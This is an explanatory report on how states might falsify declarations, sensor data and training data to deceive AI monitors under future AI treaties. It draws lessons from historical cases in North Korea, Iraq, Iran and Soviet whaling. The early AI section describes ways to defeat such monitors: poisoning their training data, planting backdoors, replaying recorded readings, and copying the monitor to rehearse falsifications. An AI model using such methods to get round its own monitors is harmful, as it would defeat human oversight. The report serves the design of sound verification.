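# Falsified declarations, sensor data and training data in the monitoring of AI agreements

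## What would a monitor of an AI agreement rely on, and what could the inspected state falsify?

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping to it. Under the nuclear treaties, a state declares what material it holds, cameras and seals monitor that material, and inspectors visit the site to compare the declaration with what they find. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence, in which states would accept limits on the most powerful AI systems and let others check that they comply. Software would do much of the checking, since a large data centre produces far more readings than inspectors could review by hand.

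The inspected state would supply much of the monitor's evidence. It would write the declarations and host any instruments the inspectors leave behind, and it has authority over the companies that run the data centres and usually over the electricity grid. A state that wanted to break the agreement would have good reason to falsify this evidence, and more opportunity to do so than anyone else.

The *inspected state* is the state whose compliance is being checked. It is also called the *host* when it houses monitoring equipment. The *inspectorate* is the national or international body that does the checking. An *AI monitor* is a machine-learning system that the inspectorate uses to read declarations, sensor data or images and flag possible violations. A *declaration* is a state's formal statement of its facilities, equipment, material or activity. Inspectors want to know whether it is true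 (*correctness*) and whether it covers everything the state had to declare (*completeness*). Data is *host-supplied* if the inspected state produced, measured or passed it on, and *independent* if the inspectorate collected it without the inspected state handling it.

### Where AI agreements stand

As of December 2026 no treaty limits AI development, so no AI monitor has worked under one. Talks between the United States and China have produced much looser understandings. In September the White House said the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans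 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Research is further along, though still mostly theoretical. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses large numbers of AI chips, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. They expect that a state could get around the hardware-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also find that the mechanisms vary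 in maturity and need more research and testing.

Claims about how a state would cheat on an AI agreement are therefore inferences, either from other treaties or from experiments.

### What an agreement might limit

Most proposals focus on computing power. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. An agreement could require states to say where their chips are, put certain data centres under supervision, or restrict *training runs*, the long computations that produce a new model. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, gives the example of a cap on the computation anyone may use for training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a weaker agreement, under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set size and accept monitoring of it. This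 would give warning of large training runs while allowing development to continue.

Baker and colleagues split the inspectorate's task in two, whatever the rule. It has to confirm that declared computing is what the state says it is, and that no undeclared computing is going on in known or hidden data centres.

In a hypothetical case, a state declares a data centre that draws 100 megawatts and says that the centre only runs finished models for users and trains no new ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine this sort of claim in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they ask how a state could show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run.

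Suppose, in round numbers, that each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, and sustains 10^15 operations per second in training. The site then holds about 50,000 chips, and all of them together would need about 23 days to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. If the state used a tenth of the site for such a run while the rest went on serving users, it would have to hide the run for about 230 days.

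Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspectorate verifies it. The data centre then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The invented site has 438 million chip-hours a year, and the forbidden run takes about 28 million of them, or 6%. To rule the run out this way, the inspectorate would have to account for about 94% of the chips' time.

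### The data and who handles it

The proposals rely on fairly similar sources. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote after a research sprint in April 2026, sketches a monitoring network for AI. It draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. The network would use power-grid data, chip export data, patterns of cloud use and voluntary *telemetry*, the readings that a facility's equipment reports about itself, such as power, temperature and chip use. Inspectors would visit a site when something looked wrong. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips and install cameras as *unattended sensors*, instruments that record inside a facility while no inspector is present. Baker and colleagues add power sensors and network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, and treat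 satellite images only as a supplement.

The table shows how each kind of data gets from its origin to the inspectorate. The last column is inferred from who handles the data on the way.

| Data | Who produces it | Who carries it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Data-centre operators, then a ministry that compiles their figures | The inspected state's government | The operators and the government |
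| Utility bills and meter records | The electricity supplier | The supplier or the operator | The supplier, the operator, or a government that can give either of them orders |
| Facility telemetry | The operator's power, cooling and computing equipment | The operator's own network | The operator, at any step |
| Cameras and other unattended sensors | The inspectorate's instrument on the host's premises | The host's cables and network, or an inspector who collects the recordings | The host, by changing what the instrument senses or by interfering with an unprotected signal |
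| Network records | The operator's switches, or a separate tap | The operator, or the inspectorate if it controls the tap | The operator for its own logs; for a tap, anyone with access to the device or its cables |
| Chip sales and export records | Chip makers and the exporting state's customs service | The exporting state | The exporting state and the sellers; the inspected state too, if it makes its own chips |
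| Satellite images | A commercial company or another state | The same company or state | The supplier, or an intruder in its systems; the inspected state can change what is on the ground |

The inspected state has the most control over the most informative channels. Only satellite images and foreign chip records can reach the inspectorate without passing through that state, and neither shows what the chips are computing. An image could confirm that the example site exists and has a large cooling plant, but not whether the chips are training models or serving them. Harack and colleagues conclude more generally that a state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computing without its cooperation.

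### Where falsification could enter

A false statement is the easiest kind of falsification, because nobody has to tamper with an instrument. For example, the operator of the 100 MW site could enter "serving" in the register for hours when some of the chips were training, or the ministry could leave a second site off its list. But the state has then given an account that other data may later contradict. Inspectors can hold the state to its account by asking early for a *commitment*, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a record. Once the state has handed over the fingerprint, it cannot change the record unnoticed.

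Falsifying a measurement means making an instrument's output differ from what happened. The host might alter the data after the instrument has produced it, or use *replay*, which means presenting recorded readings from a normal period as if they were current. *Data authentication* guards against both by proving cryptographically that data came from a given device at a given time and that nobody altered it afterwards. It does not protect against a host that changes what the instrument senses, for example by staging a scene in front of an authenticated camera. Physical protection is also limited, since a *tamper-indicating seal or enclosure* leaves evidence of entry but does not prevent it.

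Unlike a meter or a seal, an AI monitor is trained on examples that someone has to supply, which is a further weakness. Suppose the inspectorate wants software that uses a site's power use to distinguish training a model from serving one. *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help with this. Scher and Thiergart expect the task to be hard against a determined state, but more feasible if the inspectorate gets temporary access to the code running on the chips, because it would then have correctly labelled data from the right setting. However, the inspected state would still be running the workloads that produce this data.

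The inspected state could use *data poisoning*, placing false or misleading examples in the data a monitoring model learns from. This might make the monitor somewhat worse at everything, or give it a *backdoor*, a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature. The interference could happen long before the violation, so the monitor could misinterpret the readings taken at the time even if they were all authentic.

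### How capable an opponent to assume

Safeguards engineers have a standard answer to this. Keith Tolk's laboratory, Sandia, works for the US Department of Energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, a set of slides from the two organisations, the assumed opponent goes by the name "National Level Threat". This opponent:

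- knows everything about the monitoring system except the passwords and secret cryptographic keys
- can probably get a copy of the equipment and rehearse on it
- has a state's computing power, expert code-breakers, and perhaps knowledge of software flaws that nobody has made public
- can manufacture exact counterfeits of enclosures that it damages while tampering
- has full physical access to everything outside the tamper-indicating enclosures, including the cables
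- can pick up electromagnetic emissions to learn, for instance, when an instrument is taking a measurement
- has plenty of time at the site to study how the system behaves under conditions it controls

Facility operators often find this insulting and, Tolk and Zendel report, ask why the agency does not trust them. The reply is that such trust would in many cases let them alter the equipment or the data. Without adequate protection, if someone asks whether anyone has ever tried to tamper, "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'". Data from an operator's untrusted equipment can still be used as an additional check on consistency.

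An AI agreement probably needs a more pessimistic assumption, because an AI monitor is a file and is easier to copy than a camera. A state that stole or closely imitated the monitor could test falsifications in private until one passed.

A state that could cheat may still decide against it. Cryptographers use the term *covert adversary* for an opponent who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. A government that would lose the agreement over one proven falsification resembles a covert adversary. Let G be its gain from an undetected violation, L its loss if exposed, and P the chance of exposure. Cheating has a positive expected value only if (1 − P)G is greater than PL, which means that P must be below G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, a 10% chance of exposure is enough to remove the incentive.

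A long violation is also harder to hide than a short one, because the state has to falsify its data every day. If each day's check had an independent 2% chance of exposing the 230-day run at the invented site, the state would have about a 1% chance of hiding it for the whole period. Real checks are less independent than that, because a trick that gets past the monitor one day will probably get past it the next, and a monitor trained on poisoned data could fail every time.

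There are reasons to be cautious about relying on deterrence. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, and G could then outweigh any penalty. Deterrence also requires that exposure have consequences. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to invoke formal challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power, and they want anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically. It seems reasonable to design the equipment against the National Level Threat and to consider the covert adversary when deciding how often to check.

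### How treaty bodies use machine learning now

The closest thing to an AI monitor in service today is in nuclear safeguards. In 2025 the IAEA had almost 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, obtained over 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The IAEA uses AI, but only modestly. Its report on a January 2025 workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, concludes that AI has improved the sorting of open-source information and the review of surveillance footage, but cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. A year later the agency had a strategic initiative, "SGAi", to find uses for AI and deploy it. Yet its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists AI tools for verification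 among 17 top-priority capabilities that need outside support. The agency's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) lists both the deployment of AI and the oversight of AI tools in use among the themes of its November 2026 conference.

Euratom, which inspects nuclear sites in the European Union, is rolling out a tool that picks out the surveillance video inspectors should review. The tool can cut the number of events needing focused manual review over six months from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, the European Commission's research service, built the tool and says that the tool still catches everything that matters and that inspectors keep full control of the outcome.

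Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* that facilities differ too much for any ready-made model to recognise the relevant objects. The developers therefore add a small two-class image classifier to a general vision model for each camera and each area of interest. The software helps inspectors choose which images to label and applies those labels to other images, so inspectors need to label only a limited number by hand.

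The inspectors, not the host, supply the labels. But the pictures show the host's own facility, and the host decides what happens in front of the camera while the model is learning what is normal there. Because 689 of 700 events no longer go to focused manual review, an inspector would be unlikely to notice if the model had learned the wrong thing.

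## How were false nuclear declarations by North Korea, Iraq and Iran exposed?

North Korea, Iraq and Iran all promised not to build nuclear weapons when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but all three gave inspectors false or incomplete accounts. Inspectors learned this mostly from physical evidence that did not fit the accounts, with some help from intelligence agencies and a defector. The most useful example from Iraq concerns biological weapons, which a separate UN commission investigated while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated the nuclear program.

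### North Korea: dating the plutonium

North Korea's first declaration, submitted in May 1992, listed a plant at Yongbyon for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Officials told the IAEA that the plant had done this only once, in the spring of 1990, and had obtained about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. This is too little for even a crude bomb (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

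Inspectors collected samples of the plutonium and of the plant's waste. They also took swipe samples by wiping the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where operators handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in the United States, Austria and elsewhere in Europe analysed the samples.

One of the tests showed when the plant had separated the plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. Suppose that the purified material contains N atoms of plutonium-241, and let λ be the decay rate, ln 2 / 14.3, or about 0.0485 per year. After t years, Ne^(−λt) of these atoms remain and N(1 − e^(−λt)) have become americium. (Americium-241 has a half-life of over 400 years, so its own decay hardly matters here.) Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

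americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1

The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. Because N cancels out, the inspectors needed only a smear on a cloth and did not have to know how much plutonium there had been.

North Korean plutonium separated in the spring of 1990 should have had a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of roughly 0.12 in the summer of 1992. But the IAEA's results pointed to three reprocessing operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

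Having swipes as well as samples of the finished product probably helped the inspectors. If operators had blended equal amounts of one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium, the blend would have had a ratio of about 0.10, the same as two-year-old plutonium, so a single sample would have agreed quite well with North Korea's account. Incomplete purification causes the opposite problem, because leftover americium makes plutonium look older than it is.

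Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. Chemical processing does not noticeably change the proportions of the plutonium isotopes, so the product and the traces left behind should match if they came from the same fuel rods. The IAEA found a different fraction of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes than in the plutonium North Korea had presented, which meant that the plant had processed other fuel too.

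Plutonium-240 also indicates how heavily a reactor has irradiated its fuel, since it forms when plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons. The IAEA calculated a higher level of irradiation than North Korea had claimed. More heavily irradiated fuel contains more plutonium per tonne, so this too suggested that the declared total was too low.

North Korea denied everything and said that the IAEA had misunderstood. It said that it had separated a few grams of plutonium in a laboratory in 1975 and that the waste from that work had mixed with newer waste. It also said that the IAEA had not allowed properly for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, if one accepted North Korea's description of how the reactor had run. But the explanations did not account for the glove-box measurements,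 and North Korea provided few operating records to support them.

### Why the gap could be grams or kilograms

The isotope ratios showed that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing, because the ratios don't depend on the amount of plutonium. Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have processed more fuel from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor than it had admitted, which would have added at most a few tens of grams. Or it might have taken many more rods from the newer Yongbyon reactor, which could have added several kilograms.

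Albright's figures show how far apart these possibilities were. The declared operation corresponds to about 70 fuel rods, from a reactor designed to hold about 8,000. But the reactor had shut down for around 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload at least half of its fuel. That fuel would have weighed 25 to 50 tonnes and contained an estimated 7 to 14 kg of plutonium.

To choose between them, the inspectors needed to know how much fuel had gone through the plant. Further waste might have shown this, and the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores. North Korea refused access, saying they were military buildings. The IAEA then demanded a special inspection, which is a procedure for visiting undeclared places, and North Korea refused that too. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that rules on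 compliance, found North Korea in breach of its obligations, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997).

The other source of evidence was the fuel still inside the reactor. North Korea maintained that nearly all of it was the original load from 1986. If so, the rods would have had eight years of irradiation by 1994, whereas fuel loaded during the 1989 shutdown would have had only five. But a rod in the middle of the reactor receives several times as much irradiation as one near the edge. A lightly irradiated rod could be a new rod from the middle or an old one from the edge, and inspectors could not tell which without knowing its position in the reactor. The IAEA therefore asked to choose a few hundred rods from specific positions as North Korea unloaded the fuel.

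In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without the measures the IAEA had requested. It let inspectors watch the rest of the operation but not select rods. It offered to let them sample the rods later in the storage pond, but the IAEA declined because no one could then have determined where in the reactor a rod had been. North Korea had said the job would take two months, but with two machines it removed almost all of the roughly 7,700 rods in less than one. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

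All the rods still existed, but North Korea had made it impossible to match each one to its position, and without that information the measurements were of little use. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* states that the agency has never been able to verify North Korea's initial report.

### Reconstructing the reactor's history from its waste

Some of the lost history might be recoverable. In *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) asked whether inspectors could use a sample of mixed waste to check a future declaration. They simulated waste from five or six loads of fuel in a single tank and tried to work out how heavily the reactor had irradiated each load.

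Their method starts with a range of possible values for each load. It calculates the mixture of isotopes that different combinations would leave in the tank and gives the most weight to the combinations that best fit the measurements. The researchers used eight ratios between isotopes of elements such as barium, europium and samarium, and assumed 5% uncertainty in each.

A test imitated a false declaration by starting from ranges that were too high to include the true values. The estimates clustered at the lower end of each range, nearest the true values. Inspectors who saw this pattern would know that the declaration was wrong and in which direction. The method could also distinguish a history in which North Korea emptied the reactor in 1989 from one in which it did not, the question the IAEA was trying to answer in 1994.

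It could not, however, recover how long ago each load had left the reactor. When the researchers started from narrow, correct ranges, the results did little more than confirm that the data were consistent with those ranges. The estimate of total plutonium production up to 2018 began at 81 ± 3 kg and ended at 79 ± 2 kg or 83 ± 3 kg, depending on the history simulated. The remaining uncertainty is perhaps half the plutonium in one bomb, based on Albright's estimate that 25 kg would be enough for four or five.

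The researchers considered only complete unloadings, although North Korea may have removed part of the fuel in 1989. They also used simulated waste, so their test could not show how well the reactor model matches the real reactor. They recommend trying the method on reactors whose history is known. In North Korea, inspectors would still need permission to sample the tank.

### Iraq: accounting for the growth media

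After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. In April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles. It denied having a biological weapons programme and left out its secret efforts to enrich uranium (raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction).

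Iraq's nuclear omission lasted less than three months. In June, inspectors looked for calutrons, large devices that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. They photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In July, Iraq admitted to enrichment work by three methods, and in September inspectors found documents about the design of a nuclear weapon.

Exposing the biological programme took four years. In August 1991 Iraq admitted only to some defensive military research. UNSCOM eventually made progress through a *material balance*, which compares what a state should have with what inspectors can find:

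unaccounted for = opening stock + amounts received or produced − amounts used, shipped or destroyed − stock found

Using information from suppliers and foreign governments, UNSCOM established that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, but Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. Inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes, and the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted the hospitals about 85 years. Hospitals also tend to buy growth medium in small packs because it spoils after opening, whereas much of Iraq's had arrived in drums of 25 kg or more.

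Iraq replied that it had distributed the missing medium to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it there after the war. UNSCOM was unconvinced, and in April 1995 it told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the medium to make biological weapons and had used some of it for that purpose. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons.

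Iraq could invent a use for the growth medium, but UNSCOM used the sellers' records, which Iraq could not alter, to establish how much it had bought. If UNSCOM had relied on Iraq for that figure too, Iraq could have hidden the discrepancy by declaring a smaller purchase.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had been in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Within days, and before UN officials had interviewed him, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted to a crash programme, begun in 1990, to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. It then led inspectors to Kamel's farm, where they collected more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden the documents from the government as well as from inspectors.

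Kamel's defection added to the inspectors' knowledge largely because Iraq did not know what he would say. Iraq had denied weaponisation for as long as it thought the inspectors could not prove it.

### Iraq: a gap in the accounts is not a hidden stock

Kamel also told the UN officials that, on his orders, Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the war. This statement received less attention.

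Iraq secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and without adequate records. It acknowledged some of this in 1992, but it could never document how much it had destroyed, so large quantities of material remained unaccounted for over the next decade.

Before the invasion of 2003, many officials treated these quantities as weapons that Iraq still had. That February the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but that UNSCOM thought it could have made 25,000, and that Iraq had not accounted for it. Nine days later Hans Blix, then head of the UN inspectors, said of 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that were unaccounted for that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not rule it out.

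The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, reported in 2004 that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and that there were no credible signs it had resumed production. The team found some old shells but no stockpile. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent in 1991 or 1992.

This mistake is tempting because the same kind of accounting had been right in 1995. It strongly supported the claim that Iraq had lied about what its growth medium was for, since no hospital system could have used so much. But it could not show that the products were still somewhere in Iraq, as was claimed in 2003, because a state that has secretly destroyed its weapons leaves the same gap in the accounts as one that has hidden them. If both explanations would certainly produce the gap, an analyst who considered them equally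 likely before finding it should still consider them equally likely afterwards.

The size of the gap can also mislead. The 25,000 litres were what Iraq *could* have made, which is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what existed. Iraq's earlier lies made it reasonable to distrust its denials, but that distrust was not evidence of a stockpile. Proving there was one required finding it, or at least finding signs of recent production or storage.

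### Iran: particles and corrected declarations

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The IAEA visited in early 2003 and took samples. Iran had said that it developed its centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) on its own and had not tested them with nuclear material, but the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium.

Iran then changed its account several times. In August 2003 it said it had bought centrifuge parts abroad and that the particles had arrived on them. Inspectors found more particles at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran, where Iran had at first refused to let them take samples. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges with uranium there, and it gave the IAEA what it described as a full account of its past nuclear activities. The account left out drawings for a more advanced centrifuge,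 which the IAEA learned about a few months later.

The particles therefore disproved Iran's first account, but they did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium itself, as many suspected. The IAEA obtained centrifuge parts from Pakistan, the source of the design, and compared the particles on them with those from Iran. In 2005 it concluded that the results tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched particles came from abroad.

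A new investigation began after Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations in 2018 that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district. Iran denied it, but inspectors found man-made uranium particles there in 2019, according to PBS's *Iran increases stock of near-weapons-grade uranium, UN nuclear agency says*. In 2020, after Iran initially blocked access, they found more at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan.

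The types of particle helped the IAEA reconstruct what had happened. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) says that the particles at Varamin were consistent with an undeclared pilot plant that processed uranium between 1999 and 2003. The IAEA thinks that Iran eventually moved containers from Varamin to Turquzabad. But the known work at Varamin could not account for the particles of slightly enriched or slightly depleted uranium at Turquzabad. So either some of the material at Turquzabad came from elsewhere, or the IAEA did not know everything that Iran had done at Varamin.

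Iran insisted that there had been no nuclear activity or storage at either place and that it could not discover where the particles came from. Its June 2025 *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* suggested sabotage or another malicious act. Particle analysis alone cannot entirely rule out that someone planted the particles. But the IAEA also had satellite images of activity at Turquzabad and evidence linking the containers to Varamin, and it found Iran's explanations not technically credible.

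### Iran: a discrepancy that moved

The IAEA found an error in Iran's uranium accounts. In 2022 Iran dissolved uranium metal and solid waste from the old Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran and declared that the material contained 302.7 kg of natural uranium, but the IAEA's measurements did not agree.

Iran's corrected figures, submitted in February 2024, resolved the discrepancy at the plant where it had dissolved the material. But they implied that the waste had contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004, so some of the uranium that the laboratory had supposedly sent away as waste must have gone somewhere else. The IAEA traced the shortfall to undeclared experiments in making uranium metal between 1995 and 2000, and said that measurement error could not explain it. Iran disputed the calculation and wanted to revise the dissolution plant's accounts again. The IAEA replied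 that its measurements supported the corrected figures and that revising them would not help resolve the problem at the laboratory.

In May 2025 the IAEA published a longer assessment, which connected the missing uranium with the undeclared sites for the first time (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). The experiments had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal. The IAEA assessed that in 2003 Iran had used some of this metal at another site, Lavisan-Shian, to make neutron sources, components that start the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Iran had since levelled Lavisan-Shian so thoroughly that the IAEA saw no point in returning to take samples. The IAEA concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

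This time the IAEA said it could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or still kept it outside inspection. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors repeated this in its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and found Iran in non-compliance. The finding rested on Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, so the Board did not need to decide where the uranium was.

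### Iran since the attacks of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and afterwards readmitted inspectors only to undamaged facilities, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting. Iran argues that routine inspections are impossible while it faces continuing aggression (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026).

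The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is 440.9 kg. It dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Much of the material probably survived the bombing. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the IAEA's Board ordered Iran to declare what remained and let inspectors verify it.

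The IAEA also cannot account for a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. It planned to inspect the plant the following day, but the attacks began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

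### What exposed the declarations, and what remained unsettled

In each country, the most useful evidence was something the state could not easily change afterwards. North Korea could not restore the americium to the level implied by its declaration, and Iraq had no control over its suppliers' files. Several quantities also depended on one another, so a false statement about one tended to create a discrepancy in another, as when Iran's correction at one facility revealed a shortage at another. Power use, cooling and computation in a data centre are similarly linked. But a finished computation probably leaves much less physical evidence than a chemical separation. No known test of a chip would show what it had been calculating three years earlier, so an AI inspectorate would depend more on records made at the time.

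| Method | What it showed | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Americium dating | North Korea separated plutonium in more years than it declared | The quantity in each year |
| Comparing plutonium in product and waste | North Korea processed additional fuel | Whether this yielded grams or kilograms |
| Material balance | Iraq had no peaceful use for most of its growth medium; Iran's uranium accounts were wrong | Whether the missing material still existed |
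| Particle analysis | Uranium had been where Iran said there was none | How much there had been, and where it went |
| Defector and documents | Iraq had filled weapons with biological agents | How much Iraq had destroyed in 1991 |

All the physical methods required access to the site. Inspectors used satellite images and intelligence to decide where to look, but they then had to get inside with sampling equipment, sometimes at a particular moment, as with the North Korean fuel rods. North Korea and Iran could stop an investigation by refusing entry, even after the IAEA had shown that their declarations were wrong. A refusal is suspicious and can itself break an agreement, but inspectors still have to report the missing quantity as unknown.

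## What exposed false reports under the whaling and ozone treaties?

Under the whaling treaty, governments reported their own catches, and under the ozone treaty they still report their own production of ozone-depleting gases. Neither treaty created an inspectorate like the IAEA. Insiders revealed most of the false whaling figures decades later. Scientists found discrepancies under the ozone treaty by measuring the gases in the air.

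### The Soviet Union's two sets of books

The whaling convention of 1946 set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which limited catches, protected some species and set minimum lengths for others. Whalers had to report the number, species, sex and length of the whales they killed. The Soviet Union signed the convention and began breaking it in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales in all and left 178,726 of them out of their reports. (The table in their paper adds up to slightly less, 532,513 and 177,130.)

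Humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere suffered most. *Catches of Humpback Whales* (Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, 2009) reports that Soviet fleets killed 48,702 of them between 1947 and 1973 but declared 2,710. The fleets killed more than half of the 48,702 in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961.

Biologists aboard each ship accurately recorded what the whalers caught. *Mystery of the Missing Humpbacks Solved by Soviet Data* (*Science*, 2009) reported that KGB officers then took the data and wrote a second set of figures for the IWC. The biologists had to sign a promise never to release the original data.

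The state needed true figures because it ran whaling by production targets. Crews who met their target earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and planners often made one year's result the next year's target. Inspectors could therefore be frank in internal reports. In 1966, those on one North Pacific fleet recorded that it had broken the rules in catching 4,391 of its 6,006 whales and had still missed its target.

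Some of the false figures were too high. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported 52,931 fin whales but killed 44,960. In the North Pacific, it reported 11,363 sei whales but killed 7,698. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* explains this as camouflage for illegal catches, because the extra reported whales accounted for the oil and meat those catches produced. Ivashchenko and Clapham are less sure of the reason.

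The invented fin whales could account for only part of the oil from the humpbacks that the Soviet Union hid in the Antarctic. The IWC's catch limits treated two fin whales as equal to 2.5 humpbacks, on the assumption that they yielded about the same amount of oil. By that conversion, the 7,971 invented fin whales would account for the oil from about 10,000 of the 46,000 hidden humpbacks.

### Why nobody stopped it

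Around 1960 the Soviet Union doubled its Antarctic whaling fleets from two to four, even though two could easily have caught the fifth of the total catch limit that it accepted. This was a sign that its catch reports were false, but other governments may have assumed that Soviet whaling simply lost money.

Whalers on shore also ran out of whales. The station at Tangalooma in eastern Australia caught 660 humpbacks in 1960, 591 in 1961 and 68 in 1962. Whalers on Norfolk Island caught four in 1962, out of a quota of 170. The Soviet Union could not change these independent figures. But the legal catch limits were also too high, so a collapse did not show that anyone was cheating.

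Independent observers on the factory ships could have exposed the false reports. Norway first proposed them in 1954, but they didn't start work until 1972. For much of that time the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, found reasons to delay. It would not discuss observers while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention, and later it wanted a new division of the catch first. At one point its commissioner said that observers on Soviet ships should come only from communist countries. According to a secret Soviet report from the early 1960s, 60% of the whales killed by the country's Antarctic fleets were illegal catches, which the fleets would have to give up if observers came.

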